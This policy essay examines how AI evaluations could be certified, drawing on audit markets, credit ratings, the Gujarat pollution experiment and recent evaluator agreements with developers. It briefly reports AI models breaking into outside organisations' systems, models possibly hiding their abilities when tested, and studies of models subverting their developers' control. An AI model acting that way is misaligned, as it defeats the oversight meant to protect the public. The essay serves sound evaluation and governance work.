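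Requiring a developer to disclose every run prevents it from publishing only the result it prefers. In the earlier example, the lowest of 27 scores was around 42, although the model's true score was 52. A reader who sees all 27 scores can average them to get an estimate with a standard error of only about one point.

Anthropic's survey shows how disclosure can help even when the summary is poor. The company later wrote in a summary that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR could point out that this overstated the result because Anthropic had already published the five employees' initial answers in the system card for Opus 4.6.

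It is hard for a certifier to confirm that a developer's list of test runs is complete. The testing software could number each run automatically, so that deleting one would leave a gap, and the certifier could compare the list with records of computing use. But the developer controls both the software and the records. Private interviews with testers would also help, because a tester may remember a score that is missing from the log. The certifier would also have to read the list and agree with the developer on how to protect information about unreleased models.

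A list of runs cannot make up for a test that measures the wrong things. Someone other than the developer has to design a second test, based on the danger rather than the developer's questions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define their own metrics and criteria instead of just validating the company's chosen approach. One practical reason is AISI's finding that performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area is weak evidence of how much a model could help in another.

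METR's work on Opus 4.6 is the best evidence on this question. The staff survey turned out to be weak, but METR could still reach a conclusion because it had measured the model on its own tasks. Without those results, it would probably have had to ask Anthropic for much more information.

Having the certifier build a second test is the most expensive safeguard, and the results may conflict. If a model scores below the threshold on the developer's test but above it on the certifier's, the developer can claim that the certifier's test is faulty. The developer and certifier should therefore decide beforehand how to handle conflicting results. Even if the results agree, both tests may have missed the same danger, especially if the two teams consulted the same experts about how an attack would work.

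### Where should the pass mark be?

Certifiers might also respond to gaming by making the pass mark stricter. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, work out the best test when the party taking it can secretly falsify its results at a cost. Their main example is car emissions testing. In the US, manufacturers do most of it at their own facilities, and the Environmental Protection Agency audits the data and runs some tests itself, much as a certifier of AI evaluations would.

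In their model, the more a firm falsifies its results, the more it stands to lose, which can include expected fines, damage to its reputation and the expense of cheating. The best pass mark is stricter than the standard a product must meet to be acceptable, so that a firm with an unacceptable product would have to falsify its results by too much for cheating to be worthwhile.

Suppose a biology model is acceptable if its true score is below 50, and the developer loses 10% of the value of releasing the model for each point it hides, so it will hide at most 10 points. If the certifier sets the pass mark at 40, all acceptable models will pass and no others will. The developer of a model with a true score of 57 would have to hide 17 points, losing more than the release is worth. With a true score of 45, the developer would need to hide only five points, so it would hide them and the model would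 pass.

The acceptable models between 40 and 50 pass only because their developers cheat. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification" and show that the best test has to induce it. In practice, a scrupulous developer whose model has a true score of 45 would fail while a less scrupulous one with an equally good model passed, so the test would reward behavior that a certifier doesn't want to encourage.

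The result also depends on how much it costs to hide a point. If each hidden point costs only 1% of the value of release, even a pass mark of zero does not deter everyone. A developer whose model has a true score of 57 could hide all 57 points and still keep 43% of the value. According to the theory, the certifier does best to approve an honestly reported 57 about 43% of the time, so that the developer gains nothing by lying. At still lower costs, the certifier may also have to reject some acceptable models. Approving models at random would not be sensible in a weapons test, so in practice a strict pass mark works well only when cheating is expensive.

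Weak elicitation carries a risk of getting caught, but otherwise it saves the developer money, because one attempt per question costs less than ten. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that detection is most valuable when falsification costs nothing, as it does here. The test is then informative only if the person reading the result can see how much falsification took place and discount a good result accordingly. A certifier who sees in the logs that the model had only one attempt per question can treat the 42 as compatible with a true score of 57, so the developer gains nothing from the weak elicitation.

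The theory assumes that whoever sets the test wants the right outcome and knows what cheating costs the developer. The first assumption is doubtful when a developer sets its own threshold, and a certifier would probably struggle to estimate the cost. If hiding a point really costs 5% of the value of release instead of 10%, a pass mark of 40 lets through models with true scores up to 60. If it costs 20%, acceptable models with true scores between 45 and 50 fail. The theory therefore shouldn't be used to set an exact pass mark, but it is a good reason to spend money on logs and re-elicitation before arguing about whether the pass mark should be 50 or 40.

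### Should the tests be public?

If the questions are public, anyone can check them for errors, and outsiders do not have to trust the certifier. But developers can train on them, and in biology, publishing them could also help someone build a weapon.

Canada's AI safety institute argues for as much transparency as possible, according to AISI's summary. It would have evaluators explain what a test is for and how it works, but withhold details such as sensitive biological or cyber datasets to prevent misuse and keep them out of training data. Being open about the method seems right, but the proposal leaves open who checks the questions, and a secret test with a bad answer key could remain in use for years.

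A developer that wants a low score on a weapons test would gain nothing from training its model on the answers, but it would benefit from knowing which topics to make the model avoid. Keeping the questions from the public would not prevent this if the developer had written or seen them, so at least some would also have to be secret from the developer.

For harmless subjects, a certifier could publish each set of questions after replacing it. Outsiders could then check old certificates without compromising the current test. To keep scores comparable, each new set would need to share some questions with the last, and the shared questions would have to stay secret longer. Questions about weapons may never be safe to publish, so a second group of experts with permission to see them would have to check those certificates.

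Developers also want to keep some of the evidence secret. In November 2026, METR published an analysis of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, based on staff interviews and internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could give about its estimates. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up too.

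That is a serious argument, although it comes from the company that benefits from the secrecy. METR's 2025 review shows how a certifier might handle such cases. Anthropic marked each redaction in its public report. METR read the hidden passages, said whether it thought the redactions were justified, and named the ones that mattered to its conclusions. On METR's recommendation, Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of how much more computing power it had used to train Opus 4, but kept the estimate itself private. Readers therefore knew which points they had to trust METR on.

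The case for keeping thresholds secret is much weaker. Publishing a threshold of 50 would not teach anyone how to make a weapon or give a model the answers. The developer already knows the threshold, so publishing it would mainly help others check whether the developer later changes it.

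## Who should choose, pay and supervise the certifier?

Secret questions and complete logs help only if the certifier is willing to report a weak test. It may not be willing if the developer that wrote the test also hired the certifier and will decide whether to hire it again.

Suppose a developer pays a certifier $2 million a year and renews the contract 90% of the time after a favourable report but only 50% of the time after a critical one. A critical report then costs the certifier 0.4 × $2 million, or $800,000, in expected fees for the next year alone. If a lenient report has a 5% chance of being exposed, the penalty must reach $16 million to offset the financial incentive for leniency. Penalties in finance can be far smaller. The policy analyst Keller Scholl notes in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange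 that collapsed in 2022, were fined just $745,000.

A certifier under this pressure could usually favor the developer without lying. In the hypothetical biology test, it could agree that one attempt per question was reasonable, or give elicitation a 3 when it deserved a 2.

Letting the developer choose the certifier is a problem even if every certifier is honest. Suppose each certifier independently has a 20% chance of missing the flaw in a weak test. If the developer shows the test to three of them, there is about a 49% chance that at least one will pass it, and the developer can publish that certificate without disclosing the other two results.

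An evaluator that refuses payment from a developer still needs the developer to grant access to its models. California assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists other ties, such as owning shares in the assessed company or hoping to work there.

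### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing these arrangements comes from a two-year field experiment on factory pollution audits in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Many factories there had to have an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid an auditor, who measured its emissions and reported them to the state's pollution regulator.

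The experiment covered 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, moved to a new system, and the rest continued to hire their own auditors. The new system made four changes:

- Each plant received an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, so the plant could neither bargain over it nor withhold it.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
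- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, where they caused the plant no trouble and still looked plausible.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that had not hired them. This suggests that the auditors' incentives made the old reports wrong, since the same people could evidently take accurate readings.

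The plants' emissions also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Presumably, a plant that can no longer get a false reading has more reason to clean up if it expects the regulator to act on a true one.

The experiment introduced the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. A scheme that copied the central fund but skipped the repeat checks might achieve much less. A chimney is also easier to check than an AI evaluation. An engineer can soon measure the same chimney again, while re-elicitation can take weeks, and two experts may still disagree about the result. Finally, Gujarat's regulator had legal power over hundreds of plants, whereas there are only a handful of frontier developers and most can still turn an assessor away.

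### What happened when bond issuers paid for their ratings

Credit-rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for the ratings. Moody's began charging the issuers, the companies that sell the bonds, in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings before and after Standard & Poor's made the change. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's. Once Standard & Poor's also charged issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Its ratings rose for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

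Rating agencies could also override their own tests. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examined 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from pools of debt. A leading agency often adjusted its main model's results in ways that enlarged the portion rated AAA. The securities with the largest adjustments later had the worst downgrades.

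According to Scholl, before the 2008 crash, a bank that didn't get an AAA rating from one credit rating agency would go to a more compliant one. The US government had recognised these agencies, so a licence alone did not prevent the problem.

Defenders of the arrangement reply that an agency depends on its reputation, because nobody will pay for a rating that investors don't believe. There is some evidence for this. *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Ratings Agencies with Market Anticipation* (Covitz and Harrison, 2003) found that conflicts of interest did not appear to have much influence on changes in bond ratings, and that concern for reputation seemed to matter more. But reputation probably works best when an agency has many clients and its mistakes soon become visible. A certifier of frontier evaluations might have three large clients, and errors in a dangerous-capability test can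 go unnoticed for years.

Liability can also restrain a lenient agency, but it may make the agency too cautious. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 exposed US rating agencies to more legal risk. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found that agencies then gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and that their downgrades told investors less. A certifier afraid of lawsuits might likewise refuse to certify sound tests. Refusing sound tests is safer than approving bad ones, but a certifier that refuses everyone gives the public no information.

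### Five ways to organise the market

People have proposed several arrangements for AI, which differ mainly in who chooses the certifier and what happens if it is too lenient:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the certifier | Who pays | What discourages leniency | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | The fund's administrator | All developers, through a levy | Developers can't reward or punish the certifier | A voluntary fund depends on goodwill |
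| Assignment by a public body | A regulator | The assessed developer | The regulator decides who gets the work | Political pressure on the regulator |
| Competing licensed verifiers | The developer | The developer | The government can withdraw the licence | Developers can shop for an easy verifier |
| Mandatory liability insurance | The insurer assesses the risk or hires someone to do so | The developer, through its premium | The insurer loses its own money | Cover may be far smaller than the harm |
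| Overseer of auditors | The developer | The developer, with a separate levy for the overseer | Inspections of past audits | It finds bias after the event |

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund to which each company would contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at $10 million to $50 million per company. The fund would select and pay the assessors, and rotate them so that nobody worked with the same developer for too long. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum start the fund. The choice of administrator would matter a lot, because the Forum's members are the companies to be assessed. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run the fund.

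Kalkar and colleagues would make contributions compulsory. One body would decide which certifiers are qualified, and a separately governed administrator would collect the contributions and assign the work. Developers and certifiers would have no role in governing the administrator. Part of the money would pay for replications and retests, which neither the developers nor the original certifier could veto.

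Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, shows why it matters whether a company is required to fund its overseer. Meta initially put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board periodically needs more money, which only Meta can provide. By contrast, US pharmaceutical companies have had to pay fees towards the government's review of their drugs since 1992, and they can't choose a different reviewer.

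Companies that are legally required to undergo assessment can respond with minimal cooperation. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that a legal requirement can make it harder for assessors to get the support they need for deeper changes inside a company. This seems likely, but it is a smaller problem for an assessor than being subject to dismissal by the company.

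A public body could also assign certifiers without running a fund. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority can require a "skilled person" review, in which an outside expert examines a firm at the firm's expense. Either the regulator or the firm appoints the expert. For AI, it would be safer for the regulator to do so. Kalkar and colleagues note that the body in charge of certifiers could sit outside the government, which might protect it from political shifts and limits on public salaries.

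*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published by AI Frontiers and republished by the Institute for Law & AI, argues for requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer loses its own money if it underestimates the risk. Suppose an insurer covers up to $1 billion of harm from a model. If the chance of a disaster that large is 1 in 1,000 a year, the insurer needs an annual premium of at least $1 million to cover its expected loss. If a weak test persuades it that the chance is 1 in 10,000, it will charge about $100,000 and lose an average of $900,000 a year. The insurer therefore has a good reason to check for weaknesses in the test, such as giving the model only one attempt per question.

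If a disaster cost $100 billion, the insurer would still pay only $1 billion, so its premium would reflect 1% of the harm. Insurers also learn from claims, and they have no record of AI catastrophes. Koivula and Tlaie describe how German entrepreneurs responded to a fatal boiler explosion in 1865 by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers. But boilers were common, and their explosions were local. Koivula and Tlaie think insurance would be a useful addition in the long run but would need strong liability laws to work. An insurer might be most useful as a customer for certificates, since it would want to know which ones to believe.

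The US already uses the fifth arrangement for company accounts, where the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects auditors' work. Compulsory fees from listed companies and securities brokers fund the PCAOB, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees its budget. However, companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the PCAOB's supervision doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

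Kalkar and colleagues propose combining assigned certifiers with inspections modeled on the PCAOB's. The oversight body would review some certifications at random, along with high-stakes ones and any that drew credible complaints. If a conclusion lacked support, the certifier would have to pay for more testing. A certifier with serious or repeated failures would receive no new work.

This combination is probably the best available design. It has the main features of the Gujarat experiment, in which the assessed firm didn't control assignment or payment and someone else repeated part of the work. It would require a law, because no developer has to accept a certifier it didn't choose.

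### Would competition make certifiers better or more lenient?

Supporters of licensed verifiers think assignment would lose the main benefit of using private companies. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University has developed the idea of "regulatory markets", in which governments set safety outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. The policy writer Dean Ball favours a version he compares to bank supervision, and the nonprofit Fathom has turned it into model legislation. They share Schuett and colleagues' doubts about detailed government rules, and add that verifiers competing for business would have a reason to keep improving their methods.

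Scholl doubts that verifiers would compete on safety. The cheapest and fastest verifier that met the government's minimum would win the most clients. The government could threaten to withdraw a verifier's licence, but rating agencies faced little punishment until long after they had collected their fees, while a strict agency would have lost business immediately. Customers might not insist on strictness either. Someone buying a building wants it to meet the fire code, but a company buying access to an AI model might prefer one with a lenient verifier, because much of the harm from a disaster would fall on others.

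The history of credit ratings supports him. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's rose and became worse at predicting defaults.

Scholl also rejects random assignment as a way to fix the market. If a verifier receives the same amount of work however good it is, it has no reason to develop better tests, and the market loses the innovation that was supposed to justify it.

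The administrator could make certifiers compete for work by giving them evaluations with known flaws and assigning more work to those that find more of the flaws. If one certifier found eight of ten flaws and another found five, the first could get 8/13 of the assignments, or about 62%. A random draw would still decide which developer each certifier got. Both would have a reason to improve, and neither could gain anything by pleasing a developer. The accuracy pay in Gujarat's second year worked on the same principle.

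This competition would reward certifiers for finding flaws already known to somebody. Developing ways to find unknown flaws might need separate funding, and Kalkar and colleagues would set aside part of the pool for research on shared methods and for new certifiers. So Scholl's objection is convincing where developers choose the verifier, but random assignment doesn't have to end competition.

He also doubts that private verification can keep facts out of politics, and gives the example of vaccines, which are politically disputed despite their safety record. Random assignment wouldn't help with that, because a government that dislikes a certifier's findings could still replace the people who run the pool.

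### The embedded-evaluator pledges

Developers currently choose their own evaluators and negotiate terms with each one. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman quickly said OpenAI would do the same. Most of the largest US technology companies supported the idea, according to CNBC (2026), but nobody had settled how to fund the evaluators or what they could see.

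Anthropic hired Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic pays for this work directly, saying that the work is important and urgent. It acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. In a second arrangement with Anthropic, METR and other nonprofits planned to use their own funding to try out parts of embedded evaluation.

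Paying Accenture directly creates the conflict of interest that a pooled fund is supposed to remove, though Anthropic was open about it. Accenture is a consultancy, so it could also want to sell Anthropic other services. Kalkar and colleagues would forbid certifiers from selling advice or repairs to the companies they assess. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and failed to stop the fraud there.

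METR has tried to avoid such ties. It said in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It took no payment from OpenAI for investigating how the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. METR says it accepts no compensation for any of its risk assessments, although companies give it access to models and free tokens to run them.

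METR can therefore publish an unwelcome finding with less risk to its survival than a paid contractor would face. It still can't assess a company that refuses it access. Donations can also stop, and Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable to support the whole field.

People question evaluators' independence for reasons besides money. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has taken a strong interest in the dangers of AI. Kalkar and colleagues are also concerned that evaluators and developers' staff share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter. A pooled fund would not change this. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter suggesting that several evaluation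 groups be given access, which would help if the groups think differently.

### OpenAI's terms in November

The four agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November give its evaluators much more to look at than an ordinary user sees. Depending on the assessment, ITPro reports, this can include source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. But OpenAI negotiated different terms with each group:

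| Evaluator | Work | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models subvert their developer's control, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a planned test of its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
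| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Reinforcement learning, the training method in METR's assessment, rewards a model for successful behaviour.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how much can depend on details. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and how that limits the conclusions. This right is valuable because readers can at least see that there is a gap.

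Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of the assessment teams and choose which employees they speak to. (Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) The article also notes that OpenAI admits METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed. These are fair criticisms of an arrangement that OpenAI presents as independent assessment. If a developer picks the interviewees, the assessor may never speak to a tester who remembers a score that is missing from the log.

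Goodfire's work seems closest to ordinary contracting. Mowshowitz makes the same comparison and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a company that its client might buy would be a poor certifier.

### The disputed dismissals

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them, which is why a dispute at OpenAI attracted so much attention. Around the start of October, the company dismissed safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

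In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He says he received no details and nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denies leaking any.

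By contrast, Wang wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it says an investigation found that all three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It adds that the breach of trust went beyond what they had described in an open letter. It told NPR (in a report carried by KJZZ) that they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem was not limited to work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which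 included continuing to work with outside researchers.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has not published the details of the violations, and the researchers' accounts of what managers told them are unconfirmed. METR declined to comment. Both sides could be partly right, because an employee can break a rule on confidential information while doing something necessary for an investigation.

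Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. The November agreements suggest that it has not cut METR off. But the three also warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues, and Balesni wrote in a post quoted by CNBC that some were afraid to speak. Employees can decide that talking to an evaluator is risky without knowing who is right about the dismissals.

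The contract between a developer and a certifier could protect both sides by stating clearly what staff may disclose and naming someone outside the developer who can settle doubtful cases. Koivula and Tlaie want a protected channel through which assessors can report interference, with sanctions for companies that retaliate. The same protection should cover employees who answer the assessors' questions.

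### What could accreditation check?

An independent certifier can still be bad at the job. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic had run the tests with Irregular, an outside evaluator formerly called Pattern Labs. Changing who paid Irregular would not have fixed the configuration. A certifier that runs dangerous tests needs to show it can both keep a model inside the test environment and judge the result.

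Too little time and too few staff can also weaken an honest investigation. In the Hugging Face investigation, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones. The team was open about this limitation, and its report still revealed much about the scale of the attack. But a certifier working in the same way might miss a crucial log entry.

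The field has grown quickly from a very small base. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) listed six publicly known outside evaluators of large-scale AI risks as of September 2023, though it did not claim the list was complete. Three years later, METR alone had raised tens of millions of dollars, but it still had fewer than 50 full-time staff. A pool can assign certifiers at random only if it has several that are qualified for the task. If only two organisations can assess biological tests and one has a conflict of interest, there is only one left to choose.

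Accreditation could start with things an accreditor can already check, such as the certifier's technical and subject expertise, quality controls, security, and staff's financial interests. Kalkar and colleagues would accredit each certifier only for defined kinds of work, so that skill in testing classroom software would not qualify it to assess hacking tools. Smaller organisations could join to cover the necessary subjects, provided one of them remained accountable for the result.

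An accreditor can't tell from paperwork whether a certifier would notice a weak evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues suggest proficiency tests like those used for forensic laboratories, hidden among ordinary cases where possible so that the examiners don't know which ones are tests. An accreditor could prepare ten evaluations with a serious flaw, such as a disabled search tool or a wrong answer key, and require the certifier to find at least eight. If the cases are independent, a certifier that finds 90% of such flaws would pass about 93% of the time, and one that finds half would pass about 5% of the time.

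The accreditor should also include some sound evaluations, because a certifier could otherwise pass by rejecting everything. It would have to replace the cases regularly and ask people outside the usual circle of evaluators to write some of them. If the accreditor and the certifiers share a blind spot, such as ignoring how a person would acquire materials, nobody will plant that flaw, so no certifier will fail for missing it.

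Even the best certifier has no proven method for some questions, such as whether a model has noticed a test and hidden its abilities without leaving any sign. Kalkar and colleagues would require a certifier to disclose when it has no validated method for a question, and would accept "insufficient evidence" as a proper finding. An accreditor could include one or two unanswerable cases among the ten to see whether the certifier admits that it can't answer them.

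## What would a certificate be worth to regulators, courts and buyers?

Even a competent and independent certifier has to decide what to write on the certificate, and most people who read it will never see the evidence. A regulator may use the certificate to decide which company to investigate, a judge to decide whether a developer was careful, and a customer to decide whether to buy access to the model.

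Suppose the developer of the hypothetical biology test acts on the assessor's criticisms. It retrains its model without papers on dangerous pathogens, adds a search tool, allows ten attempts per question, and lengthens the test to 200 questions. The retrained model answers 72 correctly, or 36%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 29% to 43%. This is well below the 50% threshold, and the certifier finds no gap that could reverse the developer's conclusion.

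### What would the certificate state?

Kalkar and colleagues would tie every finding to a verification record. It would list the version assessed, its permitted and excluded uses, the outside tools that affect its performance, and anything the evaluators did not review. A certificate for the biology test might look like this:

| Part of the certificate | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | Version 2.1, with its biology filter switched off |
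| Claim | With a search tool and ten attempts, the model scores below 50% on questions about laboratory protocols |
| Tests examined | The developer's 200 questions and answer key, with a full rerun by the certifier |
| Access | Three weeks of access to the model, and the logs of all reported runs |
| Taken on trust | The developer's statement that it reported every run |
| Exclusions | Acquiring materials, planning an attack, and all other versions of the model |
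| Expiry | Six months after issue |
| Changes that void it | Further training, new tools, or a newly published method that raises the score above the limit |

The developer would probably prefer something shorter, such as "independently certified for biosafety".

The exclusion of other versions matters because the certificate above could be accurate while the developer's own staff use an older version that was trained on the pathogen papers. Developers also keep research models, previews for partners and versions customised for particular clients. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's most visible or best-behaved system and readers take the result as typical of the whole company.

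### When would it stop being valid?

A certified model can become more dangerous without any retraining. The developer might relax a filter, connect a new tool, or send some users' requests to a different model. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose "live certification", in which the developer keeps a current record of the conditions behind the certificate. If one of them changes materially, the certifier flags or downgrades the certificate until it has reviewed the change. A simpler alternative is to give the certificate a fixed expiry date.

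The certificate could also go out of date because of changes outside the company, even if the developer changes nothing. AISI's early list of reasons to retest a model includes new tools and longer context windows (the amount of text a model can consider at once), but also other people's discoveries, such as better software for running models as agents.

There is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a review. For the biology test, the certifier could rerun the 200 questions automatically after each update. If the model gets 86 or fewer right, the top of the confidence interval is still below 50% and the certificate remains valid. At 87 or more, the certifier suspends the certificate and investigates. The certifier should always compare the result with the original threshold instead of the previous version's score, because updates that each add two points would look harmless,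 but eight of them would take the model from 36% to 52%.

An automatic rerun uses the old prompt, so it would miss an ability that only a new prompt brings out. That is a good reason for the certificate to have an expiry date as well, after which the certifier has to repeat the elicitation.

Withdrawal is more serious than expiry. Suppose a former tester reveals that the developer ran the same version with a better harness, got 57% and never reported it. The certificate was then wrong from the start, and people who relied on it need to know. Brundage and colleagues suggest a public tracker, run by an oversight body, that would show each company's auditor and recent audit conclusions. The tracker could sensibly keep withdrawn certificates too, with the reasons, because the developer has little incentive to remove an old PDF from its website.

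### The four AI Assurance Levels

A buyer with no auditing experience may not know whether three weeks of access is a lot. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this easier to judge. The level indicates how confident the auditor is in its conclusion, good or bad, so a Level 4 audit could find that a company's safeguards are terrible. The levels are for audits of whole companies, but the same distinctions apply to a single evaluation.

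An AAL-1, or limited assurance, audit takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditor can query several versions of one system, read the model's written reasoning, switch some safety filters on and off, and see a limited amount of internal information. The auditor accepts most of what the company says. The audit can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, but it would miss abilities that need sophisticated elicitation, training runs the company did not mention, and anything the company deliberately hid.

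At AAL-2, or moderate assurance, the auditor draws its conclusions mainly from evidence it gathers itself over several months. It gets partial access to the model's internals, reviews records of computing use and samples of the training and testing logs, and interviews staff across the company. It also repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. This is enough to catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but the auditor still assumes that its samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving it.

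At AAL-3, or high assurance, a lead auditor stays for years, has full access to the models, and can examine any system or decision. Someone other than the company has to pay. The auditor would discover most concealment, though a company that had compromised the monitoring tools might still avoid detection.

AAL-4, or very high assurance, is for readers who assume the company will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues think it might be needed to verify an agreement on AI safety between the US and China. AAL-4 would require tamper-evident logs, checks on the computing hardware, unannounced inspections, and several independently selected audit teams.

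Only the lower levels are realistic for now. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in it. They described AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible, but thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic probably goes beyond AAL-1 but falls short of AAL-3 because the team cannot see the model's architecture.

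The score of 36% would support different statements at the first two levels:

| Question | What a certifier knows at AAL-1 | What a certifier knows at AAL-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model score 36%? | It reran the test and got a similar score | It reran the test and got a similar score |
| Do customers use this version? | The developer says so | It compared the tested model with the released one |
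| Were there other runs? | The developer says not | It found none in the logs and computing records it sampled |
| Did the developer follow its release policy? | The written policy requires it | It checked the release records and interviewed staff |

At AAL-1, the certifier could write: "In three weeks of testing, we found no evidence that the version supplied to us scores 50% or more on these questions." At AAL-2, it could write: "We reproduced the developer's result on the version it released and found no unreported runs in the records we sampled."

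The difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2 would matter if the developer had written 27 sets of questions and published only the lowest score. An AAL-1 certifier would reproduce that score and issue the certificate, while an AAL-2 certifier would have a fair chance of seeing the other 26 runs in the logs.

However, a higher assurance level doesn't make up for a narrow claim. A regulator may learn less from an AAL-2 certificate that covers only laboratory protocols than from an AAL-1 certificate that also covers planning and acquiring materials.

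### What the new laws require

No US law yet requires a developer to have an individual evaluation certified. Several states have passed laws on outside assessment, and Congress is considering a bill:

| Measure | Who must undergo assessment | Assessor | Assessed against | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Organisations that a state agency designates | Standards that the agency identifies | Agency must set criteria by January 2028 |
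| California AB 1405 | Nobody, but auditors must register | Registered auditors | Recognised industry standards, where suitable ones exist | January 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year | An independent auditor hired by the developer | The developer's own safety framework | January 2028 |
| Connecticut pilot | Nobody | Up to five approved organisations | Safety standards set by the state | Planned for July 2027 |
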